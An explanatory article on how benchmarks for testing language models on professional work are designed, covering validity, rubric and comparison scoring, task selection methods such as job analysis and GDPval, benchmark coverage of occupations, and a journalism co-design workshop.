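# Designing benchmarks that test language models on professional work

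## What is a professional benchmark, and what makes one valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare AI models. A professional benchmark takes its tasks from one occupation, such as medicine, law, accounting or journalism. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Machine learning researchers were the first to use these scores, but doctors, lawyers and editors now read them too, to work out whether a model could help with their jobs.

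A small reporting task shows the parts of a benchmark. US federal agencies that receive more than 50 requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) must send the Attorney General a report on how they handle them. Since 2023, agencies have had to state in the report whether they use technology such as machine learning to automate record processing. To find out what they had answered, MuckRock, a nonprofit newsroom that specialises in public records, asked volunteers to go through 120 of these reports, according to Information Today. MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA* says that the State Department had trained a model to help declassify diplomatic cables, while many other agencies were referring to the document search tools that lawyers have used for years.

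A language model could do the volunteers' job, and a benchmark could test how well it does. Each item would pair one report with an instruction to find out whether the agency uses AI and copy out the relevant passage. A grader would compare the model's output with a reference answer approved by a knowledgeable person. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from MuckRock's reporting, as one of three worked examples for newsrooms. They warned users that the human answers might contain mistakes.

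Some tasks have no single right answer. For example, many different summaries of the report for an editor might all be good. For such tasks, the designer can write a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some number of points. Checking every answer against every criterion takes a lot of expert time, so designers often use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output.

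### How graders turn answers into scores

The simplest method is exact match. The grader marks an answer right if it matches the reference answer, and the score is the percentage of right answers. Newsrooms already use this kind of scoring on their own projects. *Using LLMs in data journalism can be trustworthy* (2026), a guide from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), describes an analysis in which a model sorted Elon Musk's posts by whether they expressed the fear that majority-White countries might lose their character. In a manual check of 400 posts, the model was 93% accurate.

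That takes little effort and is clear, but a bare percentage can mislead. If only 28 of the 400 posts had voiced the theme, a model that answered "no" every time would also have scored 93%. Exact match can also encourage bluffing. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), drawing on work by OpenAI researchers, explains that multiple-choice tests reward models for guessing when they should decline to answer. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an honest "I don't know" earns nothing, even though the honest answer is far more useful in a newsroom.

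Blind comparison suits work that has no single right answer. A grader receives two pieces of work for the same task, one by a model and one by a human professional, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties. Because a tie counts as much as a win, a model that always ties scores 100%, while one that wins half the time and loses half the time scores 50%.

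Comparisons are hard to keep blind because a writer's style can reveal who wrote an answer. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test on tasks from a range of occupations, the graders were industry experts who could sometimes have guessed the author this way. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Model judges are cheaper than experts, but they often disagree with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a model judge for comparisons on the same tasks and, as a check, measured the inter-rater agreement of three model judges, which is how often independent graders give the same verdict. Any two of them agreed 72% to 77% of the time, so the result of roughly a quarter of the comparisons depended on which judge did the grading. Some of the agreement must also have been due to chance.

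With a rubric, the grader goes through the criteria one at a time. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with the negative ones for harmful or false statements. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the arithmetic:

score = points for all the criteria that the answer meets ÷ the sum of the positive points

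A response "meets" a negative criterion if it has the fault that the criterion describes. Suppose an editor writes four criteria for the FOIA item, and a model correctly reports that the agency uses AI and names the tool. But the model quotes no passage and adds a second tool that isn't in the report.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly whether the agency uses AI | +5 | yes | 5 |
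| Copies out the passage that shows it | +3 | no | 0 |
| Names the tool | +2 | yes | 2 |
| Attributes to the agency a tool not in the report | −4 | yes | −4 |

The model earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. The positive points add up to 10, so the score is 3/10. Without the invented tool it would have been 7/10.

Another answer that only copied the right passage would also score 3/10. Most editors would much prefer this answer because it contains nothing false. An editor who objects to the equal scores can raise the penalty, but no formula determines how large it should be.

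An answer can also score below zero. One that met only the second criterion and the penalty would earn −1 out of 10. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official protocol, averages first and raises only a negative average to zero. For two answers with scores of 0.8 and −0.4, the first procedure gives an average of 0.4 and the second gives 0.2. The first procedure treats a dangerous answer the same as a useless one, which is odd for a medical benchmark.

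### Construct, ecological and content validity

Careful scoring is not much use if the test has little to do with the work. Researchers discuss this problem as one of validity, a term from psychology and education. Three kinds of validity matter here.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences, uses a test of "intelligence" as an example. If the test has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent; otherwise, the high score may mean nothing. Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble those of real work. Content validity is how well the test items cover the work they are meant to represent.

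The FOIA item has high ecological validity, because it uses real documents and a reporter needed the answer. It has almost no content validity as a test of journalism, since reading government reports is one small part of the job. Its construct validity is more doubtful than it looks, because the item may measure whether the model and the volunteer who wrote the answer key define "AI" the same way. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told MuckRock that agencies apply the term very broadly to their document search tools. If a volunteer wrote "yes, uses AI" for such an agency and a model answered "no", the model would lose the point even if it had understood the report and used a narrower definition.

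Licensing exams are a more familiar example. A model's passing score on a medical or bar exam can fail in all three ways as a measure of professional work, even though it attracts headlines.

Passing a professional exam is supposed to show professional competence, the construct being measured, but multiple-choice questions mostly test recall. Exam questions also circulate widely, so a model may have seen them in training and be remembering the answers. This presence of test material in the training data, called contamination, inflates the model's score. Exam conditions also differ from those of real work. An exam question sets out the relevant facts clearly and guarantees that one of the options is correct, whereas a real client tells the story out of order and leaves out embarrassing details. Exams also omit some of the content of the job. For example, an accountancy exam doesn't require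 the candidate to chase a client for missing receipts.

The exam can still be a good test for people, because someone who can pass it can usually also hold a conversation, notice that a page is missing and ask for help. Examiners don't need to test people for these abilities, but we can't assume that a language model has them.

### From exam questions to work samples

Benchmark designers have been moving away from exams. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 benchmarks, divides the history of professional ones into three rough stages. In 2022 and early 2023, designers mostly used multiple-choice exams. Later in 2023, they turned to single tasks from the job, such as processing a legal text. Since 2024, they have tried to test longer stretches of work from beginning to end. The survey's example is SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real problems that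 programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that professional benchmarks are still "exam-oriented". Many of the 41 they catalogue are essentially exams: MedBench has 40,041 questions from medical exams and reports, and Fin-Eva has over 13,000 multiple-choice questions on finance. They also criticize designers for ignoring regulation, even though an answer in law or medicine can be technically correct and still break the rules. They point out that the benchmarks are concentrated in medicine, law, finance and programming, with almost none for manufacturing or agriculture.

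The survey's complaint seems broadly right, but it fits older question banks better than newer benchmarks such as HealthBench and GDPval, both of which grade open-ended work. The survey also reports a correlation below 0.4 between exam scores and real-world performance, but it cites no source for the figure, so the figure is best ignored.

### How people use the scores

People who choose models for a living would probably notice if exam-style scores revealed little about how models perform at work. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. Nearly all were technical people, such as engineers, PhD students and research scientists, though one was a nurse. The study is therefore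 evidence about those who build and select AI systems, and much less about the professionals who use them.

All 19 interviewees used benchmark scores to compare models with one another. For the researchers, that was often enough, since beating the previous method's score counted as progress and could decide whether a paper got published. The people in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough to release, and they did not trust the scores for that. One software developer had never seen anyone decide a launch based on a benchmark, and another interviewee got "very nervous" when colleagues proposed doing so.

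Bad scores carried more weight than good ones. After a sharp drop, a team would go back and look for the mistake, and one engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This is a sensible way to treat a weak test, because a model that fails at easy, artificial tasks will probably fail at hard, real ones, but a model that passes may still fail at them.

Interviewees distrusted benchmarks mainly because the tests differed too much from the job. One who studied medical AI had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to the clinic. Another considered many of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, irrelevant or wrong. A third compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much use for comparing the health of two people. Several had built private benchmarks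 for their own purposes, and others had given up on benchmarks and read the outputs themselves.

### The case against general benchmarks, and the reply

The best-known statement of the underlying problem is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum billed as holding everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and, at the end, a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

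They argue that tests of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" resemble the museum. Any dataset is finite, and somebody chose what went into it, usually for practical reasons. GLUE's developers, who created what was then a standard test of language understanding, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down by criteria such as licensing problems and awkward formats. No theory of understanding guided their choice. ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, drew 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% from China. Both are good collections of particular tasks. The problem is treating a high score as evidence of the general ability, as Microsoft did in January 2021 when it presented a result on GLUE's successor as a milestone on the way to general AI. A bigger dataset would not solve this, just as extra rooms would not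 complete the museum. Raji and colleagues would prefer benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff makes a point that applies directly to professional work. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for sorting irises, but even 99% might be too low for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. An average of the two accuracies means very little, because the same percentage means something different for each task.

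A professional benchmark is narrower than GLUE, but people can also mistake its tasks for a measure of something broader. Wang and colleagues describe LegalBench as having 162 tasks that cover six types of legal reasoning, but practicing law involves more than legal reasoning.

The usual reply is that general benchmarks can be useful without capturing a whole ability. They let everyone measure the same thing in the same way, so a field can tell whether it is making progress. When speech and translation researchers adopted shared tests in the 1980s, they could check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year. One academic told Hardy and colleagues that his job would be impossible without benchmarks. Raji and colleagues do not dispute that benchmarks are useful, but they object to what people claim the scores show.

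A buyer choosing between two models only needs a test that ranks them correctly, which is much less demanding than measuring how well either would do the job. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers* (2026) takes roughly this view, saying that popular benchmarks compare models at a high level but that researchers who want to extract data from their own documents need to design their own test.

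Even the ranking of models can be wrong for a particular job. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it advertised better visual reasoning. In CJR's tests, the model was slightly better at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat tested it on the closely related task of geolocation, working out what place a picture shows, and found it much worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. A newsroom that switched from o4-mini-high to GPT-5 because of OpenAI's general claim would have got much worse results on geolocation.

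## How do designers choose which of a profession's tasks to test?

A newsroom can avoid that mistake by testing models on the tasks it needs done. Someone then has to list the tasks and decide how many test items to write for each. People who write hiring tests and licensing exams have made both decisions for decades, and their methods are a useful standard for the newer AI benchmarks.

### Job analysis and critical incidents

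The developer of a licensing exam starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the occupation do, which licensing bodies often call a practice analysis. Analysts watch and interview practitioners, read manuals and draft a list of tasks. They then ask a large sample of practitioners to rate how often they do each task and how important it is. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, for example, surveys newly licensed US nurses this way and uses their answers to plan the nursing exam. The analysis produces a blueprint, which sets how much of the exam covers each part of the job. Item writers have to write questions for every part, including those where this is hard.

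According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American associations publish jointly, developers of licensing exams should show that the content matters for competent practice. GLUE began as a list of suggestions from colleagues, which would not meet this requirement.

Even when practitioners rate "checks copy for accuracy" as important, the test developer doesn't know what good or bad checking looks like. The psychologist John Flanagan met this problem in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War, when he reviewed the recorded reasons for failing 1,000 trainee pilots. Many were phrases like "poor judgment", which were too vague to help anyone design a selection test.

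In the method Flanagan set out in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954), an interviewer asks people to recall an occasion when somebody did the job notably well or badly, and to describe what led up to it, exactly what the person did and what resulted. Analysts sort a large number of these incidents into categories, then use the categories to decide what the test should cover.

Checking names in court stories may take only a few minutes a week, so a survey of working time would rank it near the bottom, even though an editor might recall the night a reporter named the wrong man. Asking people to recall incidents creates the opposite bias, because they remember disasters and forget routine work. A blueprint therefore needs both kinds of evidence and a rule for combining them.

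### How many items should each task get?

In a hypothetical example, an assistant editor at a local newspaper has four tasks. The newspaper wants a benchmark of 100 items and has rated how bad an error in each task would be, with 1 as the mildest.

| Task | Share of time | Severity of an error | Items by time | Items by time × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting press releases | 50% | 1 | 50 | 24.4 |
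| Summarizing council papers | 30% | 2 | 30 | 29.3 |
| Checking figures in colleagues' copy | 15% | 3 | 15 | 22.0 |
| Deciding whether a court story may name someone | 5% | 10 | 5 | 24.4 |

For the last column, we multiply each task's share of time by its severity, which gives 50, 60, 45 and 50. These add up to 205, so the court task gets 50/205 of the items, or about 24, compared with five under the other rule.

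The choice can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right on the first three tasks and 30% on the court task. It scores 87% on the benchmark allocated by time and about 75% on the other.

Allocating test tasks by how long professionals spend on them treats every hour of work as equally important. That suits a publisher who wants to know how much labour a model could save, but it is a poor rule for someone who might be wrongly named in the newspaper.

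Allocating items by time multiplied by severity accounts for harm, but someone has to decide that a naming error is ten times as bad as a clumsy press release. The court task would get 14 items if they chose five times instead, and 39 if they chose twenty. An editor worried about lawsuits would probably choose a different number from a defendant worried about his family.

In licensing research, Kane, Kingsbury and colleagues (1989) argued in *Combining Data on Criticality and Frequency in Developing Test Plans for Licensure and Certification Examinations* for multiplying ratings of criticality and frequency to estimate a task's importance. They used frequency where the example uses time. Frequency makes more sense if the concern is harm, because an editor who makes 20 quick decisions has 20 chances to get one wrong, even if together they take no longer than a single press release.

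A designer can also choose the number of items for each task separately from the task's weight in the score. Five items are too few to measure performance on a task well, since one answer moves the result by 20 percentage points. The newspaper could write 25 items for every task and then weight the four results however it liked, or publish them separately.

### Four places to find tasks

A full job analysis is slow and needs many practitioners, so designers of AI benchmarks often start from existing sources, of which occupational databases are the most convenient. O*NET, run by the US Department of Labor, divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks for them, most with ratings of frequency and importance. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including interpreting laws for clients and supervising legal assistants.

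A database of a profession's tasks helps designers check that they haven't missed a major part of the work. But an entry such as "analyze the probable outcomes of cases" isn't a test item until someone supplies a case, the documents and a way to tell a good analysis from a bad one.

Designers can instead ask practitioners what they regularly do. For *DOLOMITES*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) recruited 266 people from 25 fields through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each had formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience. Each described two writing tasks from their job as if teaching a beginner, giving the aim, the procedure, what the writer starts with and what the finished document contains. The researchers removed tasks that broke the rules, which left 519. Of these, 38 came from law and 20 from journalism, including writing a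 news story from an interview.

Three other experts from the same field then rated each task. They considered about 76% of the tasks likely to be part of an expert's regular work. Most benchmarks lack this useful check. A language model drafted examples of the tasks from web documents, and the practitioners who had described the tasks corrected the drafts. The benchmark had 1,857 examples.

DOLOMITES accepted only tasks that involve nothing but text, need no special software, come up at least once every few months and take between half an hour and a few days. These rules allow writing a news story but exclude conducting the interview for it, and they also exclude handling a rare emergency, however serious. Because each contributor described two tasks, the collection doesn't show how much of the job each task takes up.

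Designers can use records of real work to avoid the errors people make when recalling their own jobs. SWE-bench uses such records, as does SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark that OpenAI built from paid freelance jobs. Malaviya and colleagues decided against using logs of chatbot conversations because they do not specifically reflect the work of specialists. These logs also include only what people already think a chatbot can do. In law and medicine, the best records are confidential. The experts in *DOLOMITES* thought it important to protect somebody's anonymity in about 58% of the tasks, all of which real files would illustrate best.

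The last source is the field's documents. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called COMP-COMP, short for comprehensiveness and compactness. The method is meant to cover everything in the documents without asking the same thing repeatedly.

First, software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, like towns on a map. A statistical method called kernel density estimation then measures how crowded each region of the map is. For any point, the gap in coverage is:

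gap = log(density of the source documents ÷ density of the collection so far)

A positive gap means that the collection has too little on that subject. To avoid repetition, the method adds a new batch of documents only if the correlation between the batch's pattern on the map and the existing collection's pattern is below 0.05. It then generates questions from the documents, compares the map of questions with the map of documents in the same way, and writes more questions wherever the gap exceeds a threshold. It also includes questions from public forums to reflect what people want to know.

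Chen and colleagues tried this at one university and produced PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions. More than half of them, 13,898, come from records about staff, and only 2,661 come from forums and lists of frequently asked questions. The questions cover the university's documents well, but they don't reflect how people there spend their time, since hardly anyone spends half the day answering questions about staff. Organizations record staff details far more thoroughly than they record, say, how to calm an angry student.

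Cutting repetition can also remove important questions. Two questions about a drug dose that differ only in the patient's age would nearly overlap on the map, even if a dose that is safe for one patient could be fatal for the other. COMP-COMP seems best for checking whether a set of questions has missed a subject, after practitioners have described the work.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks for GDPval

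OpenAI combined several of these sources for *GDPval*. It took the occupations from government data and asked practitioners to write tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs.

To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. OpenAI had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by O*NET's ratings for frequency, importance and relevance.

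The rule produced 44 occupations, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists in full. They include lawyers, accountants, software developers, reporters, editors, concierges, order clerks and registered nurses. Because every task has to be doable on a computer, GDPval tests a nurse's care plans and paperwork but not bedside care. The rule also doesn't depend on which tasks workers would like to hand over.

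OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Those accepted had an average of 14 years of experience, and their former employers included BBC News, TIME and the Telegraph Media Group. Each occupation had at least five experts.

An item consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the work the expert produced in response. In one *GDPval* task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. The full set has 1,320 items, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published five per occupation, or 220. Half of the published items would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours.

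Every item went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist first checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation then judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could do it with the files provided. A third reviewer sent it back to the writer until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged possible mistakes, but the experts made the final decisions.

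This method is careful and much closer to a job analysis than most benchmarks get, but it stops short of a blueprint. Experts rated the published items 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, but they rated each item separately. Thirty typical press releases would each score well, yet together they would be a bad test of an editor. The published items involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities but only 14% of the 1,470 specific tasks that OpenAI counted. With five items per occupation, they could not have involved many more.

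Allocating 30 items to every occupation also involves a value judgement. OpenAI chose the occupations by their total wages but did not weight the overall score by wages, so concierges count as much as software developers.

### How GDPval's graders reached their verdicts

For GDPval's blind comparisons, OpenAI used graders from the occupation being tested and asked them to explain each choice. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran every model three times on each of the 220 published items and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

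*GDPval* reports 71% agreement between graders, but the definition is generous. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

One grader who calls a tie and another who prefers the human's work therefore have 50% agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would have 56% agreement. The experts' 71% is clearly better than chance, but they still often disagreed about which piece of work was better. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less when grading strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own answers.

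In the first results, which OpenAI published in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It was particularly good at layout and presentation, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. Win rates were highest for tasks that take a person under two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so OpenAI asked other experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning that using it would do real harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. GPT-5 lost around 60% of the time, so catastrophic work made up nearly 2% of everything it produced. The same experts thought that about 23% of the losses were better than the human's work, which is another sign of how much the results depend on the grader.

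The savings were also smaller than they first appeared. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as an expert, but somebody has to check the result. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries GPT-5 once and does the job from scratch whenever the attempt isn't good enough, which at a 39% win rate happens 61% of the time. The average time is then:

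about 4 minutes for the model + 109 for the review + 0.61 × 404 for the redone work ≈ 360 minutes

That is only about 1.12 times as fast as working alone. OpenAI notes that this figure leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some jobs.

### The latest scores

Models have improved a lot since then. By the time OpenAI presented *GDPval* at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a much stronger model and reported its scores on other practical tests, including AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, but not on GDPval.

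The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company runs models on the 220 published tasks and has models judge the results. For each comparison, one of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) sees two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. A statistical model converts these choices into ratings like those of chess players, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

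Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so these three are too close to rank. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is sixth with 1830. On the usual chess rating scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would mean winning about 82% of their comparisons.

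These comparisons include no human work, so the ratings rank the newest models against each other but don't show whether a model with 1866 points does better work than a lawyer or an editor. OpenAI had expected something like this and presented GDPval as a test without an upper limit, because designers could replace the human's work with a strong model's once the models caught up. Designers can then keep ranking models, but they lose the comparison with human work that made GDPval interesting to professionals.

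The public tasks are also more than a year old, and developers can train for them. OpenAI did so with an experimental version of GPT-5 and reported that its performance improved.

### What GDPval leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval has only 30 items for each occupation and is expensive to grade. It also says the benchmark excludes physical work, tasks that involve personal data or a company's own software, tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and communication between people. In journalism, these exclusions cover most of the work done before writing, such as finding a source, winning their trust and noticing when they avoid a question.

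The model gets a complete brief and one attempt, so it never has to work out what the task is or revise a draft after someone objects. To see how much the brief helped, OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model that needs a full brief every time is much less useful than you would expect from its win rate.

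### Which jobs have no benchmark?

GDPval covers 44 of more than 900 occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, matched 29 other benchmarks to O*NET to find out how much of the gap they fill. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark prompts, and 924 of the 18,797 tasks (about 5%) had that many. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

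A language model tags each prompt with every O*NET task that seems to match. A task counts as covered once it has five prompts, and an occupation counts as covered once one of its tasks is. This makes the count of occupations generous, because five very similar prompts about leases would be enough to cover the drafting of legal documents, and with it the whole occupation of lawyer, even if the other 21 tasks had no prompts. The count of tasks is rather strict, since a benchmark with one prompt for each of the 22 tasks would cover none of them.

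The choice of benchmarks also lowers the coverage figures. Mercor mostly used public benchmarks that require the model to carry out a task, and left out those that require only answers or advice. It also skipped benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, and capped the number for each group of jobs because software engineering would otherwise have dominated. Mercor says that any incomplete list will understate coverage and that its results are provisional. The 90% figure needs extra caution because it also depends on a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

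Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding that most of the economy has no benchmark, because that would mean a lot of work for the experts it supplies to AI developers. It pays those experts a total of $4 million a day and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX, which are among the 29. This interest doesn't make the map wrong, and the company explains its method openly, but its numbers are best read as a low estimate of how much of the economy benchmarks cover.

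An academic count from September 2026 gives different results. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) reports 14,767 papers since January 2022 that introduced or updated a benchmark. Wang had a language model label them by field and scoring method, and checked by hand that a sample of the papers belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurate the labels were. The fields below match Mercor's job groups only roughly.

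| Field | Share of benchmark papers, January–August 2026 (Wang) | Occupations covered (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computing | 19.7% | 29 of 36 |
| Healthcare | 12.8% | 12 of 89 |
| Finance and business | 11.6% | 33 of 48 |
| Law | 3.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Education | 2.6% | 9 of 62 |

Healthcare has many benchmarks but poor coverage on Mercor's map, partly because O*NET splits it into 89 occupations and partly because Mercor's rule against advice would exclude a benchmark like HealthBench. Law is the reverse, with few papers but only seven occupations to cover. Wang has no separate category for journalism.

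Both counts are relevant to a common complaint that designers favour work that is well paid, digital and easy to grade. Designers do favour digital work, often deliberately. GDPval requires tasks to be digital, and DOLOMITES accepted only text. In Wang's count, only 2.3% of the 2026 papers tested systems that control a robot or another physical body.

Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a large wage bill, which is average pay multiplied by the number of workers. A million modestly paid clerks can have a larger wage bill than a small profession of highly paid specialists. GDPval's selection rule also favors large wage bills, which is why it includes order clerks and rental clerks. Small occupations with middling pay get less coverage. Mercor gives the example of legal work, where benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of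 legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

The evidence that grading affects the choice of tasks is weaker. Wang found that 59.6% of the 2026 papers scored against a reference answer or a fixed formula, down from 72.6% in the same months of 2024. Scoring by model judges rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, while scoring by people fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Designers clearly prefer cheap grading, but these figures cover only existing benchmarks. Nobody has counted the tasks that designers dropped because they couldn't grade them.

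Almost no benchmarks test the work of legal secretaries, which suggests that designers start with the occupations where the most money is and then look for tasks they can grade. Legal secretaries work mostly with documents, and many of their tasks, such as filing the right form by the right date, should be easy to check. Software has more benchmarks than any other profession, but it is weaker evidence because the reason could be that programmers are well paid, that they work on computers or that a grader can run what they produce.

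## What do practitioner workshops contribute?

A designer who wanted to test the work of legal secretaries could get a list of their tasks from O*NET, but would have to ask people who do the job which mistakes a lawyer would notice in a draft. Practitioners often only write or check benchmark items. OpenAI's experts did both for GDPval, but OpenAI chose the occupations and the scoring method. In co-design, practitioners also help decide what gets built.

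Co-design often starts with a workshop. The most fully documented one for a professional benchmark is a day-long meeting about journalism that researchers from Northwestern University organised in 2025. It took place in May, according to *Benchmarking AI Tools for Newsrooms*, Hacks/Hackers' notice for a later talk by the organisers. Charlotte Li, a PhD student on the team, told CJR that her motive was to find out whether journalists could use any existing score to decide which model to use, and when.

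### A day with 23 journalists

Li and colleagues invited 23 people who had worked with generative AI in news or built tools for it. Ten worked for long-established news organizations, five for universities and three for nonprofit or public media. The other five came from a digital publisher, a news agency, a start-up, a software company and a local outlet.

In a survey before the workshop, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it was to benchmark models on various newsroom tasks and journalistic values. The organisers used these ratings and earlier research to pick six of each. The tasks were extracting information from documents, semantic search (searching by meaning instead of exact words), summarizing, turning stories into other formats such as quizzes, background research and fact-checking. The values were accuracy, transparency, uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness.

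The day began with an introduction to benchmarks and a discussion of how the participants' own organizations evaluated AI. Everyone then joined two 90-minute sessions in groups of three or four, one about a task and one about a value. The organizers assigned people to groups by their survey answers and tried to mix backgrounds. At the end, all 23 participants met again to discuss what had been difficult and what to do next.

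Six specially trained researchers led the groups and took notes on what participants said and where they agreed or disagreed. The researchers did not record audio, so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. Participants also wrote their answers on sticky notes, which the researchers photographed.

The team studied the notes using thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages by subject and group the labels into themes. The six note-takers met straight after the workshop to compare what they had heard. Li then labelled all the notes, grouped the labels and wrote memos about the themes, which she revised after the note-takers commented.

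### From a newsroom task to a test

Each of the task groups worked through four sets of questions:

1. How do you use AI for this task, or how would you? Participants wrote down what they would give the model and what they would expect back. They then discussed which uses most needed a benchmark, for example because they were common or affected readers.
2. What does a good result look like, and who gets to decide? Participants listed the qualities they wanted and the likely pitfalls, then tried to turn these into general criteria.
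3. How would you test a model on this? Participants thought up a prompt and described a good and a bad answer. They also discussed how to make sure that the test measured what they intended, which is the problem of construct validity.
4. What data could you use? The groups looked for existing datasets, or for people who could supply new ones. They considered how well the data would match the way journalists really do the task, which is the problem of ecological validity.

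The groups on values began differently, by describing when the value comes up in their work and what makes it hard to live up to. They then imagined how a model could violate it. The last two sets of questions were the same as for the other groups. Asking about violations is useful because a specific lapse, such as quoting a source without naming it, is much easier to test for than "transparency".

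The order of the questions also makes sense because, like Flanagan's critical incident technique, it gets people to talk about particular cases before they generalise. But fitting four parts into 90 minutes leaves about 22 minutes for each, including the time people spent writing on their own. People can suggest ideas for tests in that time, but they would need far longer to write good tests.

### What the journalists found difficult

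All six note-takers noticed that participants cared a lot about whether a model could do their exact job, but struggled to turn this into a test for journalism in general. In the group on summaries, people said that length and reader engagement matter if the audience will read the summary, while bias and attributing claims to their sources matter more if a reporter will use it for research. A summary of a narrative feature should also keep some of the story's tension, which wouldn't make sense for a summary of a budget.

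Search has the same problem. Suppose an archive holds 20 documents about a landlord. One search tool returns five documents, all relevant, and another returns 40, including all 20 relevant ones.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of returned documents that are relevant) | 100% | 50% |
| Recall (share of relevant documents that the tool returns) | 25% | 100% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% |

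A benchmark that reported the average would rank the second tool higher. That ranking is right for an investigative reporter who must not miss anything, but wrong for someone who only needs a reliable document to check a date.

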